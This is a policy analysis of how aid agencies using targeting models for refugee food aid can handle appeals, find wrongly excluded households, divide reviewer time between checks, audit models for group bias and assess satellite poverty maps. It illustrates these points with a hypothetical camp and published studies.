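UN agencies' immunity usually keeps courts from hearing disputes over food lists, but the Kenyan government's role may make a court case possible. WFP says the Department of Refugee Services led the rollout of the categories, and the department confirmed the removals in Dadaab. A family could argue that the department made the decision and therefore owed them fair procedure and written reasons under Kenyan law. A court might accept this, but a family without food would struggle to bring a case. In Jordan, people harmed by a project that the World Bank finances can complain to its Inspection Panel. The panel can investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies, but it can't put anyone back on a payment list.

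An agency can create an outside step itself by agreeing to be bound by a panel of, say, a lawyer from a local legal aid group, a staff member of a charity not involved in the food programme, and a refugee from another section of the camp. The panel would need access to the file and the power to award a place. If the agency can ignore its decisions, the panel is only advisory. The workload is modest. If reviewers in the invented camp refuse 810 appeals and one family in ten goes to the panel, it will hear 81 cases. At two hours each, that is 27 six-hour working days.

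### The workload in the camp

Suppose that in the invented camp, 15% of the 6,000 wrongly excluded households appeal, as do 5% of the 14,000 that the model correctly excluded. Suppose also that reviewers uphold 80% of the appeals from wrongly excluded households and 10% of the others.

| | In need | Not in need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeal | 900 | 700 | 1,600 |
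| Reviewers uphold | 720 | 70 | 790 |
| Reviewers refuse | 180 | 630 | 810 |

At 45 minutes each, 1,600 appeals take 1,200 hours. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases would finish in 20 working days, or four weeks. They would spend an average of one hour and 40 minutes for each family in need that gets food, which seems like little time compared with searching the whole list of excluded households.

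Real programmes may get many more appeals. In Kenya, one in ten households complained. At that rate, the camp's 50,000 households would file 5,000 appeals. Ten reviewers would need over 12 weeks to review them, and families would have to wait through several distributions.

In Jordan, staffing did not match demand. The National Aid Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees assigned to Takaful. Human Rights Watch calculates that this came to 934 appeals per employee, if they all worked on nothing else. At the camp's pace, that would take each employee about 117 working days. The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, or roughly 100 calls per operator each working day. If the Fund really answered 98% of grievances, its staff probably spent very little time on many of them.

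The camp can save time by separating simple corrections from disputes that need investigation. If 600 of the 1,600 appeals concern a fact that a clerk can check in ten minutes, such as the number of children, the total time falls from 1,200 hours to 850. The clerk corrects the fact, reruns the formula and tells the family the result immediately. If the new score still excludes the family, they should keep the right to a full review, since the formula may have missed something else.

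The assumption that reviewers uphold 80% of sound appeals matters more than the time per case. An appeal should be easier to judge than a file alone, because the family has said what is wrong, but an agency should test the 80% figure with planted appeals before relying on it. If reviewers recognised only 30% of sound appeals, they would restore 270 families in need instead of 720 in the same 1,200 hours.

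Even with good reviewers, the success rate of appeals can mislead. The camp's agency could truthfully announce that it upheld 49% of appeals, but its exclusion error would have fallen only from 20% to 17.6%, because 5,100 of the 6,000 wrongly excluded households never filed.

### Where the places come from

The 790 households that win their appeals need places, but the model's first list fills all 30,000. The agency could hold back 790 places (about 2.6%) from the start, which would drop the 790 lowest-ranked households from that list. Suppose half of those households are in need, since they sit close to the cut-off. The agency would then feed 720 families in need through appeals and leave out 395 others, a net gain of 325.

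Alternatively, the agency could fill every place and remove one recipient for each successful appeal. If it removed the lowest-ranked recipients, the totals would be the same as with the reserve. But these households would lose food they had started to rely on, and many would appeal, creating more work and requiring more removals. Removing recipients at random would be worse, because four in five recipients in the camp are in need. Of the 790 households removed, 632 would be in need, and the net gain would shrink to 88 households.

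A reserve is therefore better, although it has drawbacks. Removing a recipient household makes sense only when there is good evidence about that household, such as proof that it registered twice, and the household then needs notice and its own appeal. Places also open up as households leave. If 1% of recipient households left the camp each month, that would free 300 places a month, enough for all the successful appeals in under three months.

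The agency can't know in advance how many places it will need. With 5,000 appeals and the same success rate, it would need about 2,470. It could hold back 1,500 places, decide appeals in batches, and release whatever remains to the next households on the list once the last appeal is closed. If the reserve runs out, the agency should tell families who win their appeals that they are in a queue, order the queue by need, and show donors how long it is. Reviewers should not know how many places are left, because they might refuse sound appeals to stay within that number.

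WFP will face this choice in Malawi. It has announced that it can give $8 a month to only 35,000 of the more than 65,000 refugees in Dzaleka camp, according to allAfrica's *Funding Shortages Force WFP to Prioritise Food Assistance for Refugees in Malawi*. WFP, UNHCR and the government have promised stronger complaint channels. A reserve in the same proportion as the camp's would be about 920 places and cost roughly $7,400 a month. If donors paid for those places on top of the 35,000, successful appeals could restore people's aid without taking it from anyone else.

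## Finding wrongly excluded people who do not appeal

In the invented camp, appeals restore only 720 of the 6,000 wrongly excluded households (12%), mostly because 5,100 never appeal. To reach those households, the agency has to remove whatever keeps them from appealing, or look for them itself.

### Why people do not appeal

Many people don't know how to complain. Ground Truth Solutions, an organisation that surveys people about the aid they receive, found that 64% of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and 46% of the Bangladeshis living near the camps knew of a way to complain. Others know how to complain but not that they were excluded. If an agency announces only the names of recipients, a family that doesn't hear its name may assume that its turn will come later. A family missing from the register has no score, so a clerk who looks it up finds nothing to review.

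Online and phone channels exclude some of the people who most need them. In Oxfam's *Assessment Awareness Levels and Access to Information on Social Protection Schemes* (2021), a survey in Cambodia, 83% of people aged 18 to 29 had internet access, compared with 48% of people with disabilities and 38% of people over 65. Among people with both a smartphone and internet access, 18% didn't know how to read or write on the device.

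A helpdesk avoids that problem, but people have to travel to it. In India, 65% of women who received direct benefit payments needed their family's permission to go out, and a chaperone went with them to collect the money, according to MicroSave Consulting's *Female beneficiaries' experience of receiving DBT* (2022). About 20% felt unsafe travelling to the payment point. Permission is probably harder to get for a trip to file a complaint, which may bring the family nothing.

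In some places, people need an influential person to speak for them. In Ground Truth Solutions' *I ask you to involve us* (2025), a refugee in eastern Chad says that nobody helps a person who has no *boulama*, an influential local figure, to represent them. Another says that the go-betweens sent to the camps sometimes misreport what people tell them. If the go-between also helped draw up the list, a family has to complain through the person it is complaining about.

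Some wrongly excluded people may have good reason to be afraid to appeal. Rohingya refugees know that Bangladesh passed their details to Myanmar, the country they had fled. *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports that UNHCR staff said they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them. In 2025, several hundred families in two of the older camps lost their food after refusing fingerprints and iris scans. Although they did not lose it for complaining, their neighbours could easily conclude that arguing with the camp office is dangerous.

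People whose complaints go unresolved may also be less likely to complain again. India's income support scheme for farmers promises to deal with complaints within two weeks. MicroSave Consulting found that many people had waited for months and did not know about the deadline or their right to take the complaint to a higher level.

### Measuring who complains

Agencies usually report how many people know about a complaint channel or how many complaints arrived. Neither figure shows which groups do not complain, and no aid programme seems to publish rates of complaint use by sex, age and disability. Ground Truth Solutions' survey in Bangladesh found that households headed by men knew more about the aid available than those headed by women, but it did not measure their use of complaint channels. Ground Truth Solutions (2024) also reported a lack of data on the needs and views of disabled people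 in the Rohingya response. The closest figure to a rate of use is WFP's for Kenya, where people with disabilities submitted fewer than 1% of feedback cases.

To interpret such a figure, an agency needs to know how many people in the group could have complained. Suppose that 2,000 of the camp's 20,000 excluded households include a disabled person, and that these households file 16 of the 1,600 appeals. Their appeal rate is 0.8%, compared with 8.8% for the rest. Unless the model is far more accurate for disabled people, something is stopping them from appealing. The agency can calculate the same rate for widows, people over 65 and each section of the camp if clerks record who appeals.

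It can then test a remedy, such as mobile teams that collect complaints. In Cox's Bazar, the Bangladeshi district with most of the Rohingya camps, the UN migration agency (IOM) and the Danish Refugee Council (DRC) send out such teams, partly to reach people with disabilities. IOM and DRC's *Rohingya Refugee Response* (2025) reports 32 teams in the second quarter of 2025, and their *Bangladesh* (2025) reports 43 in the third. By then 117 staff and refugee volunteers, including those at 46 fixed information points, were serving more than 500,000 people, or roughly one for every 4,300. If the appeal rate of disabled people rises where the teams go and stays flat elsewhere, the remedy is working.

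### Comparing three ways to use reviewers' time

Even with better outreach, many families will not appeal, so the agency has to start some reviews itself. Suppose the camp's staff review the 4,000 excluded households closest to the cut-off, and 45% of them are in need. Staff could instead pick 4,000 excluded households at random, of which 30% would be in need. The table uses the same assumptions about reviewers as for appeals. They recognise 80% of the households in need, wrongly accept 10% of the others, and take 45 minutes per case.

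| | Appeals | Nearest the cut-off | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households reviewed | 1,600 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly excluded households among them | 900 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Wrongly excluded households restored | 720 | 1,440 | 960 |
| Households added that are not in need | 70 | 220 | 280 |
| Person-days of six hours | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Households restored per person-day | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

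A reviewer handles eight cases a day, so the last row is 8 × 0.8 × the share of reviewed households that are in need. Appeals do best because 56% of the households that appeal are in need. But the agency can't choose how many appeals it gets, so it should hear them all and then review the households nearest the cut-off. If those households appeal at the same rates as the rest, the two methods together restore about 1,940 families, or 32% of the 6,000, in about 650 person-days.

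Each method misses different households. Appeals miss people who can't or dare not complain. A review of the 4,000 households nearest the cut-off misses the other 4,200 wrongly excluded families, whose scores are further away. A typical case is a mother whose record lists another family's cattle, which makes her appear better off and puts her score far from the cut-off. A random sample can include her, but it misses four in five families like hers.

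Spending some time on random cases still seems worthwhile. If the camp's staff spent 100 of the 500 person-days on them, they would restore aid to 96 fewer families than if they spent every day on cases near the cut-off. But they would read 800 files from the whole excluded list, and could discover a type of mistake that affects hundreds of households.

Staff can also search the records for contradictions. In April 2026, WFP replaced equal rations for about 1.2 million Rohingya in Bangladesh with three levels, based on a 2025 survey of households, according to The Straits Times' *UN looks to boost food security for Rohingya in Bangladesh*. Most refugees now get $12, $10 or $7 a month each. Associated Press' *Food assistance slashed for hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees trapped in* (2026) reports that households headed by children belong in the $12 group and that around 17% of people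 receive as little as $7. If a child-headed household receives $7, that is probably an error, and a simple database query could find every such case. Staff could also list households with no phone, no recent interview, or very different results from two methods.

None of these methods finds a family that isn't on the register, so staff also need a source other than the agency's own lists. They can walk through one block of shelters and compare the people living there with the register. Clinics can also refer families, since nurses see hungry families who would never visit a helpdesk and could pass on a name with the patient's permission. *Bangladesh*, a collection of testimony from Rohingya patients of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, includes people who can't make ends meet on the new rations.

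A review that the agency starts can also do harm if the household has to prove its case. In 2025, UNHCR checked whether Syrian refugees on its lists were still in Lebanon, and WFP suspended aid to 42,000 households until they confirmed they were still there. By mid-September, around 20,000 had their aid back, though this figure may count either households or people. Some of the rest had presumably left the country. Others may have missed the message or been too ill to respond, but their aid remained suspended too. The agency should visit or phone a household that does not respond before suspending its aid.

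### Which households to check when places are fixed

As with appeals, each restored family displaces another if the camp can't exceed 30,000 places. Reviewing the 4,000 households nearest the cutoff adds 1,660 in total, so the 1,660 lowest-ranked recipients lose their places. If half of those recipients are in need, the agency gains 1,440 families in need and loses 830.

Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, work out which households to check in this situation. They start from aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the outcome that stays unpredictable however well a model uses the available data. For example, two families may give the same answers to every question, yet only one is in need, perhaps because of a debt that nobody asked about.

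Their mathematics assumes that every household is either in need or not, and that its score is the true probability of need given the data. A check always reveals the truth. The numbers of places and checks are fixed, with fewer checks than places. Under these assumptions, the best plan uses two scores, a and b. Every household above b gets a place unchecked. The agency checks those between a and b and gives a place to each one in need. Households below a get nothing. Two conditions determine a and b:

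- the share of households between a and b = the share the agency can check
- the share above b + the share that are between a and b and in need = the share that can get a place

Checks near the top of the ranking are mostly wasted because nearly all those households are in need, and checks near the bottom rarely find anyone who is. The model's original cut-off always lies between a and b, so the agency also has to check some households that the model selected.

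In the camp, about half of the households near the cut-off are in need. With 4,000 perfect checks, the agency would check ranks 28,001 to 32,000 and give places to the first 28,000 households unchecked. It would find 2,000 families in need for the other 2,000 places. The model alone would have given those places to only about 1,000 families in need, so the gain is about 1,000. If the agency made all 4,000 checks below the cut-off instead, it would find 1,800 families in need but displace about 900 others in need, a gain of about 900.

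Real reviewers make mistakes, which affects whom the agency should check. If they fail to recognise 20% of the families in need, the check would remove about 200 families that the model had rightly selected. That may be acceptable before the first distribution, when nobody yet relies on the food. After that, the agency should check only excluded households and use a reserve or new money to add those who were wrongly excluded.

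Cortes-Gomez and colleagues also calculate that an additional check gains a(1 − b)/(1 − b + a) families. If a is 45% and b is 55%, this is 0.225, or about one more family in need for every four or five checks. The gain per check falls as the number of checks grows, because the agency has to move on to households whose need is less in doubt.

One more check is worth as much as 1 − b more places, which leads to a simple rule for dividing a budget:

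b = 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of a place).

If a place costs $120 over the whole programme and a check costs $12, b is 0.9. The agency should give places without a check to households with at least a 90% chance of being in need, then spend the rest of its money on checking households further down the ranking and on places for those confirmed to be in need. If a check costs $60, b falls to 0.5. Checking isn't worthwhile if a check costs as much as a place, or if the money runs out before every household above b has a place.

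In Lebanon, WFP suspended its appeals for Syrian refugees from April to September 2025 and spent all available funds on families it had already selected. Under the rule above, this was right only if checks were expensive or there wasn't enough money even for the families most certain to be in need. The suspension is harder to defend because people who appeal are more likely to be in need than others near the cut-off.

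In the paper's simulations, which had places for 35% of the population and an equal number of checks, checking raised the share of places that went to people in need from 82% to 98% when scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a useless model that gave everyone the same 50% score, it raised the share from 50% to 75%. Checks added almost nothing when the scores already separated people in need from everyone else almost perfectly.

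Cortes-Gomez and colleagues then used real data to predict which people in the United States had low incomes. When there were places for 30% of people and checks for 30%, checking raised their best model's precision from 65% to 80%. With a simpler model, random checks raised precision only from 60% to 65%.

Targeting models for aid are usually weak near the cut-off, so they should benefit too. But an agency would first have to turn its scores into probabilities, for example by counting how many surveyed households with similar scores were in need. The theory also doesn't cover the mother with someone else's cattle on her record, because it assumes that a family with a 5% score has a 5% chance of being in need, and her score is based on wrong data. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the scores can lead an agency to check the wrong households, and they leave the problem of unreliable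 checks to future work.

### More checks or a better model

An agency with money to improve its targeting can also buy better data or a better model. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Perdomo set out a way to compare such improvements with wider access to help. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo applied the idea to finding the people in greatest need.

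In the paper's setting, an agency ranks everyone by predicted welfare and checks people in order, starting with the lowest. Success is the share of the worst-off people whom it checks. The paper divides the gain from checking slightly more people by the gain from slightly better predictions. If this ratio is above 1, an extra percentage point of capacity helps more than an extra point of accuracy.

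The theory assumes that welfare and the model's errors follow normal, bell-shaped distributions, and that a model's errors are unrelated to its predictions. One number then describes its accuracy: R², the share of the variation in welfare that it explains. The general formula needs a computer, but it becomes simple when half the population counts as worst-off and the agency can check half:

share found = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π.

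Using a model with an R² of 0.25, the agency finds 66.7% of the worst-off. A better model with an R² of 0.35 would find 70.2%. If the agency keeps the old model but checks 60% of people instead of 50%, it finds about 76%. Checking ten percentage points more people therefore gains around 2.7 times as much as raising R² by ten points, and is better value unless it costs more than 2.7 times as much. In the camp, this would mean checking 5,000 more households, or 625 person-days of work.

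Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small increase in the number of people an agency can check helps more than better prediction when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can check no more people than that group contains. Better prediction helps more when the model explains almost none of the variation, or when it is already nearly perfect and capacity matches the size of the group.

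They tested this on 553,980 periods of unemployment in Germany. Their model predicted how long each would last, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% lasted more than a year. An employment office would have found 28% of these cases by checking 10% of jobseekers, 56% by checking 25%, and three-quarters by checking about 40%. The results broadly followed the theory, although the data did not meet its assumptions.

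A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one page, found 1% to 8% fewer of these cases. An office could make up the difference with a few more checks, and its staff could see how the tree reached each result.

Novissi's phone-based model had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test, equivalent to an R² of about 0.17. This is just inside the range where adding reviewers helps more than improving the data, but the model's R² against real consumption was probably lower, so better data might have been the better investment for Novissi. National proxy means tests, which often explain half the variation, are well inside the range. The comparison assumes that checking someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. This is reasonable for a visit but not for a ration, so the result supports hiring more reviewers but is of little use in deciding where to set the cut-off for food.

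### Helping people contest a decision

The simplest way to help someone who can't travel is to visit them. In Lebanon, WFP-trained social workers began visiting Lebanese families affected by the conflict in 2025 to assess their needs. But visits are slow. If each one takes an hour and a half, including the walk, the camp's reviewers will restore aid to 1.4 families per person-day near the cut-off, half as many as before. They can phone most households and visit only those without a phone, those with a disabled member, and those whose answers conflict with the record.

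A visit also gives the family a chance to speak without a go-between. The visitor should see the mother alone if possible, since a husband or block leader may answer for her. The mother should know beforehand that nothing she says can reduce her current aid. Otherwise, she has good reason to say that everything is fine.

Neighbours can help check a list, since they know who arrived last month, who is bedridden and who died. The agency should ask them "Who lives here that we haven't met?" rather than "Who is poorest?", because residents' rankings of their neighbours' poverty in Bangladesh were less accurate than rankings based on phone data. It shouldn't read out the names of excluded families, as many people would be ashamed to hear theirs. Several small meetings, including separate ones for women and minorities, are safer than a single public one. Refugees in Chad's Ouaddaï province believed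 that distributions systematically left out certain ethnic groups, and people there are unlikely to say so in front of those they think are responsible.

Refugee-led organisations can notice when the same mistake affects many families. In Wadi Fira, another province in eastern Chad, a woman told Ground Truth Solutions that people needed a household of five or more to get a shelter. Some refugees had lost their parents while fleeing Sudan and were alone. A young man who asks for an exception will probably hear that he doesn't meet the criteria, but an organisation can bring 60 such cases to the agency and ask it to change the rule.

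Such groups can also campaign before a rule takes effect. When WFP announced its three ration levels, the Rohingya Human Rights Centre and the Korean charity ADI demanded a transparent and fair process so that vulnerable households would not lose out, according to OhmyNews' *자금난 시달리는 WFP, 로힝야 난민 식량 지원 축소 예정*.

An agency that relies on these organisations should pay them for the work and give them a named contact who must reply. It also needs to let people contact it directly, since a refugee-led group may favour its friends over its rivals. One refugee in Ouaddaï wanted aid workers to use people's own statements "and not those of the camp managers".

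Legal help is most useful where a law applies. A paralegal in Kenya could use section 35 of the Data Protection Act to ask a charity or ministry for a new decision, and could file 200 nearly identical requests if 200 families had the same wrong entry. The paralegal couldn't take a UN agency to court, but could still ask for the record, write down the family's account and track deadlines. Most families won't need a lawyer for this. A trained volunteer who could read the notice and knew the next step would have helped the people in India who waited for months without using their right to take their cases to a higher authority.

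### Chatbots and the cases of Razia and Azmat

A chatbot can take complaints at night, in several languages, from people who can't leave home. An opinion article in The National gives two examples from a Rohingya camp. Razia, a woman in the camp, was wrongly removed from a food register. A chatbot looked into her case and passed it to a person, and she was back on the register within a day. Azmat, an elderly man, lost his food because he could not update his fingerprints or other biometric data, and he found nobody who could hear his case.

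The article cites no source for either story, and no first-hand account of either seems to be public. The stories are useful illustrations, but they aren't evidence that chatbots restore people's aid.

Better-documented cases from the same district resemble Azmat's but differ in one important respect. In The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025), Afzol Mia, who has lived in Nayapara camp since 1991, says his family received no rice, cooking gas, soap or clinic care from March 2025 because they refused fingerprints and iris scans. "They said it was optional, then they took away our food," a refugee told the magazine. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that 300 to 400 families were cut off in the Nayapara and Kutupalong registered camps.

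In Rohingya Khobor's *Biometric Aid Cutoff*, a UNHCR spokesperson said that the agency explains why it collects the data and how it protects that data. According to the agency, people who face no protection risk and choose not to verify their identity lose their food aid, but can get it back if they complete the process. The article also says that those affected reportedly kept their shelter and healthcare, which conflicts with Mia's account of the clinic.

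Mia's family could therefore regain its food by giving in, but that remedy would not help a man whose worn fingertips the scanner can't read. He needs a person with the authority to accept a photograph or a neighbour's word. A chatbot that can only tell him again to update his biometrics would leave him excluded.

A chatbot that handles appeals should never refuse one. It can record the complaint in the person's own words, give them a case number and pass the file to a named reviewer, who must answer by a fixed date. It should transfer the conversation to a human immediately if somebody mentions violence, illness or having no food, or asks for a person. Staff can test it by posing as applicants, including one who writes badly and one who hints at a threat without naming it.

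Even a very good chatbot will mostly help people who already find it easy to complain. If internet access in the camp were like Cambodia's, more than six in ten people over 65 could not use a chatbot by themselves. A volunteer could type for them, but the agency might as well let the volunteer file the appeal.

### When a map leaves out a whole area

Suppose a poverty map rates a district as slightly too well off for aid, which excludes a settlement of 3,000 households. Nobody there receives a notice, a score or a case number. *Grievance Redress Mechanisms in the Public Sector* (2022), a review of research on complaint systems, describes these systems as a way to seek redress for services people "rightfully should have received". The residents can't easily show that they should have received aid, because the agency never assessed them individually.

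Areas can also lose aid they used to get. In Chad's Lac province, food distributions ended abruptly in 2023, and residents told Ground Truth Solutions that they felt abandoned. The organisation doesn't attribute the end of distributions to a map or a model, but a family there would have had the same difficulty finding a decision to appeal.

If no individual has a decision to contest, the agency has to let others ask. The SAFE AI framework gives communities a right to contest, but leaves open who may exercise it. A workable rule would accept a request from any of these:

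- a group of residents, say 30 households, without requiring a chief's signature
- a local council, school or clinic
- a charity or refugee-led organisation that works in the area
- people who have fled the area and can describe conditions there
- a donor, or a member of the agency's own field staff

The person who asks should only have to give a reason to doubt the map, not prove it wrong. The reason could be a flood since the date of the images, a clinic's count of malnourished children, or metal roofs that a charity donated. The agency then visits a small random sample of households within a fixed time, perhaps three weeks, and publishes its answer. Someone other than the map's makers has to decide, and money has to be set aside for areas that turn out to qualify.

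Residents can collect some of the evidence themselves. HelpAge International's *Voice and accountability in the Older Persons Cash Transfer* describes how trained older volunteers in Kenya surveyed 544 recipients of the state's cash payments for older people, and how groups of older people discussed the programme with county officials. Volunteers in an excluded district could do the same, but they would need to interview people who receive nothing.

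The effort would probably be worthwhile even if most requests revealed no mistake. Visiting 60 households at an hour and a half each takes 15 person-days. If only one request in ten reveals a real mistake, the agency spends 150 person-days to find one settlement like this. If 60% of the settlement's 3,000 households are in need, the agency finds 1,800 families, or 12 per person-day, more than three times the figure for appeals in the camp. This estimate excludes the work of registering the families and the cost of their food, which may well be the larger obstacle.

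A system based on requests favours areas with good connections. Members of parliament will ask on behalf of their voters, and a district with a radio station and three charities will produce a better file than one with neither. The agency should therefore choose some of the areas to visit itself. In Colombia, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues applied their theory to places instead of people, using data on landmines in the municipality of Granada. They assumed there was enough capacity to clear the 10% of areas that were contaminated. With their best model, 39% of that capacity went to contaminated areas. The figure rose to 70% when they also simulated checks on an equal number of areas around the cut-off.

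For a programme like Novissi, which paid people in 100 of Togo's 397 cantons, this would mean visiting cantons on both sides of rank 100 before approving the list. The gain might be smaller than for landmines, because poverty is a matter of degree and a landmine is either present or absent. If bad data led the map to place a canton at rank 300, the error would still be missed unless someone spoke up for the canton or it was chosen for a random visit.

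Complaint records can suggest where to look for wrongly excluded people, if staff check which areas send few or no complaints as well as which send many. In Cox's Bazar, agencies pool their anonymised complaints every month in the *Common Feedback Platform (CFP)* (2025). An agency that did this across a country could calculate complaints per 1,000 residents in each district. A poor district that sends none may have no working phone mast, or nobody there may have heard of the programme.

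In the Trumanitarian podcast *Less of the Same*, Sophie Tolstrup of Ground Truth Solutions warns against setting priorities in "faraway rooms" without listening to the people affected. In a war, staff may be unable to visit a district safely, but they can still phone people there, interview families who have just left and ask drivers who deliver there. If that fails, staff should mark the district as "not assessed" on the map and name the person who has to look at it again when the road opens.

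## Auditing the model and publishing what is found

Suppose that 1,500 of the 50,000 households in the invented camp are herding families, and that the agency built its formula from a survey of settled farmers. Ten goats are savings for a farmer but may be all that a herding family has left after a drought. A reviewer who compares such a family's file with the family's own account will find ten goats in both and will probably confirm the score. The facts in the file are correct, but the formula gives goats the wrong weight for this group, and a reviewer can detect that only by comparing herding families with everyone else.

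An audit can reveal errors that affect a whole group, such as a district that a map wrongly ranks as too wealthy for aid, or a fault that affects every household with a certain kind of phone. If a formula wrongly excludes herding families, appeals and visits might restore aid to some of them one at a time. With evidence about the whole group, the agency can correct the formula for all of them.

### Deciding what to measure

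The auditor first needs a statement of purpose precise enough to test. "Supporting vulnerable households" is too vague, but if the agency aims to feed the 30,000 households most likely to run short of food before the harvest, the auditor can measure how far the model's list falls short of that goal.

The definition of need can greatly change a model's measured error rate. *AllotNet* reports results for one ranking method on real household surveys under two definitions. In 2019 data from Cox's Bazar, the ranking missed 75% of the households in need according to a composite measure of food insecurity, but 49% of those with a poor diet. Part of the gap arises because 105 households met the first definition and 538 met the second. In Libyan data, only 10 and 19 households met the two definitions, and the paper treats the resulting error rates as noise.

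### Who is missing from the data

An error rate covers only the people the auditor could have sampled, so the next step is to compare the register with an independent count, such as a census or a count made by walking through several blocks of shelters.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, whose staff use a commercial platform to shortlist jobseekers for employers. The audit found no records for people aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. No test of the platform's accuracy would have revealed this gap. Gender was missing from 24% of the records, so any comparison of men and women left out those cases.

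The survey used to train the model can have gaps too. In *Mapping on a Budget*, Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025) note that many surveys used to train satellite models cluster in a few places or favour places that are easy to reach. They wanted to help Togo's agriculture ministry, which surveys about 2,000 households a year, decide where to collect more data.

Part of their method scores a planned survey by dividing each group's share of the population by the square root of the number of households surveyed in that group, then adding up the results. A lower total is better. Suppose 80% of a country lives in the lowlands, where surveyors visited 400 households, and 20% in the uplands, where they visited 25. The total is 0.8/20 + 0.2/5 = 0.08. Adding 75 upland households lowers it by 0.020, while adding 75 lowland households lowers it by only 0.003. The extra upland visits are therefore better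 value even if each costs three times as much as a lowland visit.

The choice of groups matters, however. When the researchers tested the approach on American population data, balance across land cover types predicted a model's accuracy better than survey size did, but balance across administrative areas predicted it slightly less well than survey size.

### Measuring both errors

The auditor has to visit recipients as well as excluded households. In the camp, staff could draw 400 of the 20,000 excluded households at random and find that 120 of them, or 30%, are in need. The 95% margin is

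1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points, so the model has probably left out between 5,100 and 6,900 households in need.

The exclusion error differs from this 30% because it is a share of everyone in need, including recipients. To calculate it, staff also visit 400 of the 30,000 recipients. If 320 of them (80%) are in need, an estimated 24,000 recipients are in need across the whole list. The exclusion error is then 6,000 out of 6,000 + 24,000, or 20%, with a margin of about 2.5 points. The other 80 recipients visited are not in need, so the inclusion error is also 20%, with a margin of about 4 points.

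These margins assume that staff draw households individually from the whole list. To reduce travel, they might instead choose 20 blocks and visit 20 excluded households in each. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so each extra visit in the same block adds less information. Statisticians multiply the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of visits per block and ρ measures how alike neighbours are. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, the margin grows from 4.5 to 6.3 points.

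The survey must measure need directly, for example by asking what the family ate and spent. It must not reuse the proxy that trained the model, which is what the rural Novissi test did. The interviewers also shouldn't know whether the model selected a household, because they might look harder for signs of wealth in recipients' homes.

### Why small groups need extra visits

Herding families make up 1,000 of the camp's 20,000 excluded households, or 5%, so a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them. Suppose nine of those 20 (45%) are in need, compared with 29% of the other excluded households. The true figure for herding families could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%. That range includes 29%, so the auditor can't tell whether the formula treats them worse.

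For a margin of 5 points, the auditor needs

1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² ≈ 323

households from the group. Since there are only 1,000 excluded herding households, about 245 will do, because the sample then covers a quarter of them. Staff would add 225 herding households to the 20 they already have. If 45% of the 245 are in need, the true figure lies between about 40% and 50%, clearly above the rest of the list.

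The extra visits distort the overall figure unless the auditor corrects for them. In the enlarged sample of 625, about 35% are in need, because herding families are heavily overrepresented. Weighting each group by its real share of the list brings the estimate back to 30% (5% × 45% + 95% × 29%).

To estimate the exclusion error for herding families, staff also need to make about 100 extra visits to those who receive food, because a random sample of 400 recipients would include only about seven of the 500 in the camp. If 450 of the 500 are in need, the group has 900 households in need in total, and the model has missed half of them. Among everyone else, it has missed 19% of households in need.

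The full audit takes about 1,130 visits of an hour and a half each, or roughly 280 six-hour person-days. During these visits, staff will meet about 220 wrongly excluded families, who should get places immediately. Correcting the weight the model gives to goats could help up to 450 herding families.

An auditor who compares many groups will sometimes find a difference that isn't real. With 20 comparisons at the usual 95% standard, one will on average look significant by chance. Drawing a second small sample from that group before changing the formula usually shows whether the difference is real.

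### When the overall figures look fair

The Barcelona audit shows why auditors should break results down into smaller groups. Overall, men and women fared about equally well. Galdón-Clavell divided each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women's ratio was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, although this was based on only 285 people.

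For aid, the auditor should calculate this ratio among people in need, because one group may be poorer than another. In the camp, 60% of herding families and 60% of other families are in need. Of those in need, 50% of herding families and 81% of the others receive food, a ratio of 0.62.

Most audits make these comparisons at the current budget. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) recommends also testing how each group's relative chance of selection would shift if the model's accuracy or the number of places changed. Suppose a formula rates one group half a standard deviation too well off, and scores follow a bell curve. When there are places for 60% of everyone else, about 40% of the group gets one, which is two-thirds of everyone else's rate. When a budget cut leaves places for only 20% of everyone else, about 9% of the group gets one, which is less than half of everyone else's rate. Because a cut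 can make the same bias more damaging, agencies that are cutting their lists should repeat the group comparison at the new cut-off before they use it.

### Poverty maps in towns and villages

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023), Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock tested poverty maps in ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and the United States. In each country they trained a model on three-quarters of the surveyed areas, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

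| Test | Whole country | Urban areas only | Rural areas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured wealth ranks | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest 20% of areas that the map found | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

The maps seem to get much of their national accuracy from the visible differences between cities and villages, since cities are usually richer. That helps little in a programme that works only in rural areas. An agency should therefore ask for the map's accuracy within the area where it will be used. In most countries, this will be lower than the national figure.

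The researchers then simulated programmes that gave aid to the poorest 20% of areas nationwide. In eight countries, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less than they would have with survey data. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas got 2 to 3 points more. In those two countries, wealth depends less on whether a place is urban, and the maps tended to miss poor people in cities.

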